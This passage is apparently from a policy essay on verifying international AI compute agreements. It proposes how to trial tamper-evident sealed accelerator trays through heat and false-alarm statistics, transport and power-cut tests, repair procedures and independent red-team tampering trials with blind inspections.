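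Under the draft, the most sensitive network has no outside connection, so an enclosure's "all OK" messages could not reach a verifier without an exception to that rule or a courier to carry them. The draft also bans conferencing cameras and microphones from the protected rooms, and a security officer might well object to a verifier's cameras too. Inspectors could still enter, but only if a cleared employee stayed beside them at all times, much as in nuclear inspections.

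These conflicts are probably solvable, but they are easier to solve before companies build the rooms and order the accelerators. If companies install sealed hardware in 2028 without considering verification, the parties to a later agreement might have to replace the enclosures or find a way to transfer control of their keys.

### What would count as a tested tray?

Petrie and Aarne's design goals indicate what a trial should measure. The enclosure should fit standard racks, rarely give false alarms and do little to obstruct cooling, slow the links between accelerators or make the hardware less reliable. Petrie and Aarne set no pass marks for these goals, so the figures below are one way to turn them into tests for a tray with four accelerators, sensors in its walls and an alarm that does no permanent damage.

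**Months at full power.** A data centre could seal all 72 trays in four racks, which hold 288 accelerators, and run ordinary training on them for five months next to four unsealed racks doing the same work. The comparison would show whether the enclosure makes the chips hotter or slower. Training also produces sudden changes in load that might disrupt the sensors. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped between eight and nine times a day, and at that rate each tray would go through about 1,300 stops in five months.

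A trial of this size would be less informative about reliability. At the Llama 3 rate, each group would have about 16 hardware faults. If the enclosure doubled the number of faults, the trial would probably show it, but a 20% increase could easily be lost in random variation.

Testing 72 trays for five months would provide 30 tray-years of data on false alarms. If there were none in that time, the operator could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one per tray in ten years. That would be acceptable for a reversible alarm, but a cluster of 100,000 accelerators could still have up to seven false alarms a day. Showing a rate below one per tray in a hundred years would take ten times as many trays or ten times as long. The designers must fix the alarm limits before the trial begins, which the researchers in the radio-sensing test did not do.

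At $100,000 each, the 288 accelerators would cost about $29 million, more than the low end of the budget for the entire flexHEG programme. An enclosure developer would therefore need a partner that already owns the machines and can do useful work on them during the trial.

**Transport and power cuts.** Some trays should travel by ordinary lorry before the trial, because a design that gives false alarms on the road cannot be installed in large numbers. Testers should also disconnect a group of trays for several weeks and secretly open half of them. When the power returns, the verifier must be able to tell which ones they opened, so a design that relies on a battery lasting only a few days would fail.

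**A repair procedure.** Ordinary data-centre technicians should open trays, replace parts and close the trays again while an inspector watches. The trial should record how long it takes to return each tray to service, including the time needed to issue new keys, take a new reference measurement for the sensors and update the register. Many of the 16 or so expected faults would not require opening a tray, so the testers would have to schedule extra repairs. In some of these, a member of the red team should play a dishonest technician who tries to leave a device inside before the new reference is recorded.

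In attack trials, the red team should be independent of the manufacturer. It should have the full design, months of time and dozens of enclosures to practise on, since a state would have all three. A real tray contains about $400,000 worth of accelerators, but for most physical attacks a dummy with electric heaters in place of the chips would work just as well. The sensors, mesh and altered cooling for a tray might cost about $2,000 in mass production. Even if early copies cost ten times as much, 100 dummies would cost about $2 million.

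Inspectors would then examine the repaired trays in a blind test. If they found 29 out of 29 altered trays, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that inspectors detect at least 90 per cent of attacks of that kind. The inspectors should also examine about 300 untouched trays. If they flagged none of these as altered, the false-alarm rate would probably be below 1 per cent.

The testers should publish the results even if the red team succeeds, though they could leave out the method. The results should include the time per tray, the cost of the equipment, the number of failed attempts and the share of repairs that inspectors noticed. Suppose the team needs 40 hours for each tray. A host that wanted to alter 2,048 accelerators, as many as DeepSeek used for V3, would have to open 512 trays. That would take about 20,000 hours, or ten people working for a year, which any state could afford.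 But if one attempt in three set off the alarm and erased the keys, the host would also have to explain about 250 trays with missing keys.

Accelerators change quickly, and the results for one tray may not hold for the next model, which may give off more heat or need different pipes and connectors. Testers could repeat only the heat and false-alarm trials if the wall and its sensors stayed the same, but they would have to repeat the attack trials too if the new model needed a different wall.
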